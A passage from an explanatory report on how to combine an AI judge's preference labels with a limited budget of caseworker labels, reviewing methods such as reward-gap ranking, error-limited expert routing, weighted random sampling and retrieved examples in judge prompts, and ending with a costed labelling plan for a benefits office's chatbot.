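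A large positive gap means the label fits the general pattern of GPT-4o's choices. A gap near or below zero means the label conflicts with that pattern, and such labels are wrong much more often. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends those with the next-lowest gaps to people. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the machine labels with the larger gaps. Then the process repeats. In most experiments, people labelled 1% of the full dataset in each round.

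By the end, people had labelled 6% of Anthropic's chat data and 7% of OpenAI's summary data. The final reward model then relabelled both datasets in full, and a policy was trained on the new labels with DPO. The table gives win rates against the model before preference training, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels used for training | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
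| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing which pairs people labelled mattered, since labelling the same number of random pairs achieved much less. But 6–7% of these datasets is about 9,700 chat labels and 6,500 summary labels, far more than the office can afford. Smaller numbers also helped. In a version that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, the first 930 or so human labels raised the reward model's accuracy on summaries from 74.7% to 78.1%, while five rounds without any human labels raised it only to 75.2%.

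The claim to match full human labelling has a serious weakness. Before the experiments, the researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that contradicted its predictions, 25% of the chat labels and 20% of the summary labels. They treated the resulting labels as correct because they considered many of the originals mistaken. They may well be right, and training on the reversed labels did give better policies. But the reversals also made the "human" labels more consistent than real people's and easier for a reward model to predict. A team that collects only 6% of the labels can't clean them this way, because the cleaning used all of them.

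The ranking can also miss the errors that matter most. If a judge always prefers longer answers, the reward model learns that preference too, so a wrong label based on length gets a large positive gap and lands at the end of the ranking presumed safe. People check only a few pairs from that end (under 0.1% of the data), to catch gross misunderstandings. For the office's 20,000 pairs, that would be fewer than 20, which is too few to detect a moderate length bias. Detecting it still requires human labels on randomly chosen pairs.

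### Setting a limit on wrong labels

Candès and colleagues also send the uncertain cases to experts, but they first set a limit on errors. A team might require that, with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of the labels in the finished dataset are wrong. It ranks the items from most to least certain, according to the model, and has experts label a small random sample. It uses that sample to work out how far down the ranking it can accept the model's labels before the errors might exceed the limit. Experts then label the remaining items.

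Suppose the judge is wrong about 2% of the most certain half of the office's pairs, 10% of the next quarter and 30% of the last quarter. Accepting the judge's labels for the first three quarters puts errors in 3.5% of the dataset. The office can also accept a small part of the last quarter before errors reach the 5% limit, and caseworkers have to label the remaining 20% of all pairs. That is 4,000 labels, or $18,000 at the earlier price, not counting the initial sample.

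The guarantee holds even if the judge's uncertainty scores are poor, because the random sample measures its actual errors. Poor scores only mean that experts have to label more. If the judge is overconfident about one group of questions, the team can first use a small labelled sample to adjust the scores for that group.

This method suits a small dataset that has to be accurate, such as a few hundred questions about appeals, better than a large training set, because the number of expert labels grows with the size of the pool. It also treats the expert's label as correct, so a 5% limit means little on questions where two caseworkers disagree 25% of the time.

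A router similarly decides whether to send each pair to a person or a model. The router in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024) learned from pairs that had both kinds of label, and looks for the division that should produce the best reward model. A new service has no such pairs to learn from. Candès and colleagues describe a router that chooses among several cheap models instead. It considers confidence as well as accuracy, because a model that is always right but always unsure would still send every item to the experts.

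### Combining doubtful and random pairs

Labels for doubtful pairs can't go straight into the correction formulas. If caseworkers check only pairs where the judge is probably wrong, they might disagree with it half the time, and the formulas would use that as the judge's error rate for all pairs.

The solution is to choose pairs at random but give doubtful pairs a higher chance of selection. The office could flag 2,000 of its 20,000 pairs as doubtful, then label 10% of those and 1% of the rest. Each labelled pair then counts as 10 pairs if it was flagged and 100 if it wasn't. If caseworkers disagree with the judge on 50% of the flagged pairs and 15% of the others, the overall disagreement rate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 15%, or 18.5%.

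This takes 380 labels, 200 of them on doubtful pairs. Every pair should have some chance of selection. If a pair had none, the office would learn nothing about pairs like it.

### Showing the judge how people decided

The simplest way to reuse human labels is to put them in the judge's prompt. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this on a very large scale to build a set of reward models. For each new pair, a search finds up to eight similar pairs that people have already labelled. The prompt includes those pairs, their labels and notes on what a good answer to that kind of question needs. Several models each judge the new pair more than once, and the majority vote decides.

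The human labels also determine which pairs the judges label next. After each round, the researchers tested the current reward model on the human-labelled pairs. They fetched eight similar unlabelled pairs for every pair it got wrong, but only one for a pair it got right with 90% confidence.

Liu and colleagues measured how often each procedure reproduced the labels in their human-verified set:

| Procedure | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
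|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| Models guided by people, with similar labelled pairs | 93% | 84% |

The bottom row has an advantage because the people who produced the verified labels also used search engines and AI models to check answers. People working without those tools would match such labels less often. Another experiment avoids this problem by comparing the reward models trained on each kind of data. Adding pairs that only models had checked raised the average score on standard tests by just 0.1 points. Including similar human-labelled pairs in the judges' prompts added another 0.9, and having people check the pairs directly helped more than either.

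Reward models improved much more when the human raters had more help. The models started at 71.0 points and reached 71.4 when raters saw only the conversation and the two answers. They reached 72.1 when raters also had notes on what a good answer needed, and 74.2 when raters could use search engines and other tools as well. So the office may gain more from giving its caseworkers the current rules and time to look things up than from collecting extra labels quickly.

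Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 labels at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each. The experiments don't show how well the method works with 200 examples. Using so few should be easier in a narrow field, though, where many questions depend on the same few rules and a similar past case is often available.

Adding examples to a judge's prompt doesn't always help. In Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries, fixed examples lowered agreement with human labels. Examples similar to the case being judged may work better, and newer judges may get better results with examples, but the office should test the prompt with and without them before it labels 20,000 pairs.

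### Which kind of human label to buy

People can supply more than one kind of label. A caseworker might spend 24 minutes working out the right decision and scoring an answer against it, or 6 minutes on a quick comparison. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a budget between the two. In its setting, two models each guess the same unknown value. An expensive label gives the true value, while a cheap one records only which guess is closer.

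They prove that cheap comparison labels can't completely replace expensive labels that give the true value. If the true values contain any information that the comparisons lack, the uncertainty grows without limit as the share of expensive labels falls to zero. For example, if both models guess far too high, knowing which is closer isn't enough to work out how far off they are.

Cheap labels are worth including when

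$$\rho > \frac{e_1 - e_3}{e_2 - e_3}$$

Here $\rho$ is the price of an expensive label divided by that of a cheap one. $e_1$ measures the information available with the true value, $e_2$ with only the comparison, and $e_3$ with only the models' guesses. The right-hand side is therefore the information an expensive label adds divided by the information a cheap one adds. If a full check adds three times as much information as a quick comparison but takes four times as long, the office should collect some of each. If it takes only twice as long, this rule gives no reason to collect comparisons.

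The difficulty is knowing how much information each label adds. Dong and colleagues tested their method on 5,512 online requests that people had scored for politeness, and used 1,000 fully labelled requests just to plan how to divide the budget. The method gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on human scores. However, they were estimating how politeness relates to words such as "maybe", not training a chatbot, so the rule is only a rough guide for preference data.

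### What each method needs

| Method | Main assumption | Fewest human labels behind the results above |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected win rate | People label a random sample of the judge's pairs | No minimum, but about 300 for a margin of 5 points |
| DB-DPO (Xia and colleagues) | The same, or reliable weights for pairs from elsewhere | About 740, supplied by a model |
| Corrected image training (Pham and colleagues) | The judge hasn't learned from the correcting labels | 25% of all pairs |
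| Reward-gap ranking (*RLTHF*) | The judge's mistakes break its usual pattern | About 930 for a first gain, 6,500 for the full claim |
| Error limit (Candès and colleagues) | The expert is right | Depends on the limit and the size of the pool |
| Similar cases in the prompt (Liu and colleagues) | Past cases resemble new ones | Roughly 100,000 |
| Budget division (Dong and colleagues) | An initial labelled set shows what each label adds | 1,000 for planning |

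None of these methods solves the earlier problem of mistakes that human raters share with the judge.

### A label plan for the benefits assistant

On the earlier assumptions, the office has $20,000, a caseworker's label costs $4.50, and the judge can label one pair for each of a month's 20,000 questions for $800. Setting up the judge costs $6,200, not counting the caseworker labels for checking it. That leaves $13,000, or nearly 2,900 labels, which the office could divide like this:

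| Purpose | Labels | Pairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the judge | 800 | 100 from each of four groups, two labels each | $3,600 |
| Correcting the judge | 1,000 | Random, from the judge's 20,000 | $4,500 |
| Fixing doubtful labels | 600 | Those with the lowest reward gaps | $2,700 |
| Examples for the judge's prompt | 180 | Common questions and difficult rules | $810 |
| Testing the trained chatbots | 300 | Fresh questions, 100 for each of three versions | $1,350 |

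This comes to 288 hours, or about 14 weeks for four caseworkers each spending five hours a week on it. The pairs for checking stay separate from the others.

The 180 examples should come before the random labels, because they affect every label the judge produces afterwards. If a fifth of the questions are in the second language, a simple random sample would include only 200 of them. The office could instead label 400 second-language pairs (10% of them) and 600 English pairs (3.75%). Each labelled second-language pair then counts as 10 pairs, and each labelled English pair as about 27.

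The caseworkers can pause after the first 200 or so random labels to check how often the judge agrees with them. If it agrees on 95% of the ordinary English questions, there is little left to correct, and they can use their remaining labels on other kinds of questions. If it agrees on only half of the second-language questions about eligibility, its labels for that group are no better than coin tosses, and no formula can extract information from them. The office should then leave those labels out of training and rely on the bilingual employees' own labels.

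The office could train one chatbot on the judge's labels alone, a second with the correction, and a third with the doubtful labels fixed, all using the same 20,000 pairs. Caseworkers would then compare each one with the current chatbot on 100 new questions. A hundred comparisons can reveal only large differences, of 10 points or more. If the three versions do about equally well, the office should keep the simplest.

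Before training any of them, someone should read the pairs on which the judge and the caseworkers disagree. If they agree on 80% of the 1,000 random pairs, about 200 disagreements remain, and many may have the same cause, such as a rule missing from the judge's prompt. Adding the rule and relabelling all 20,000 pairs would cost another $800. The caseworkers' labels would still be valid, so the office could recalculate the correction for the improved judge without buying more of them.
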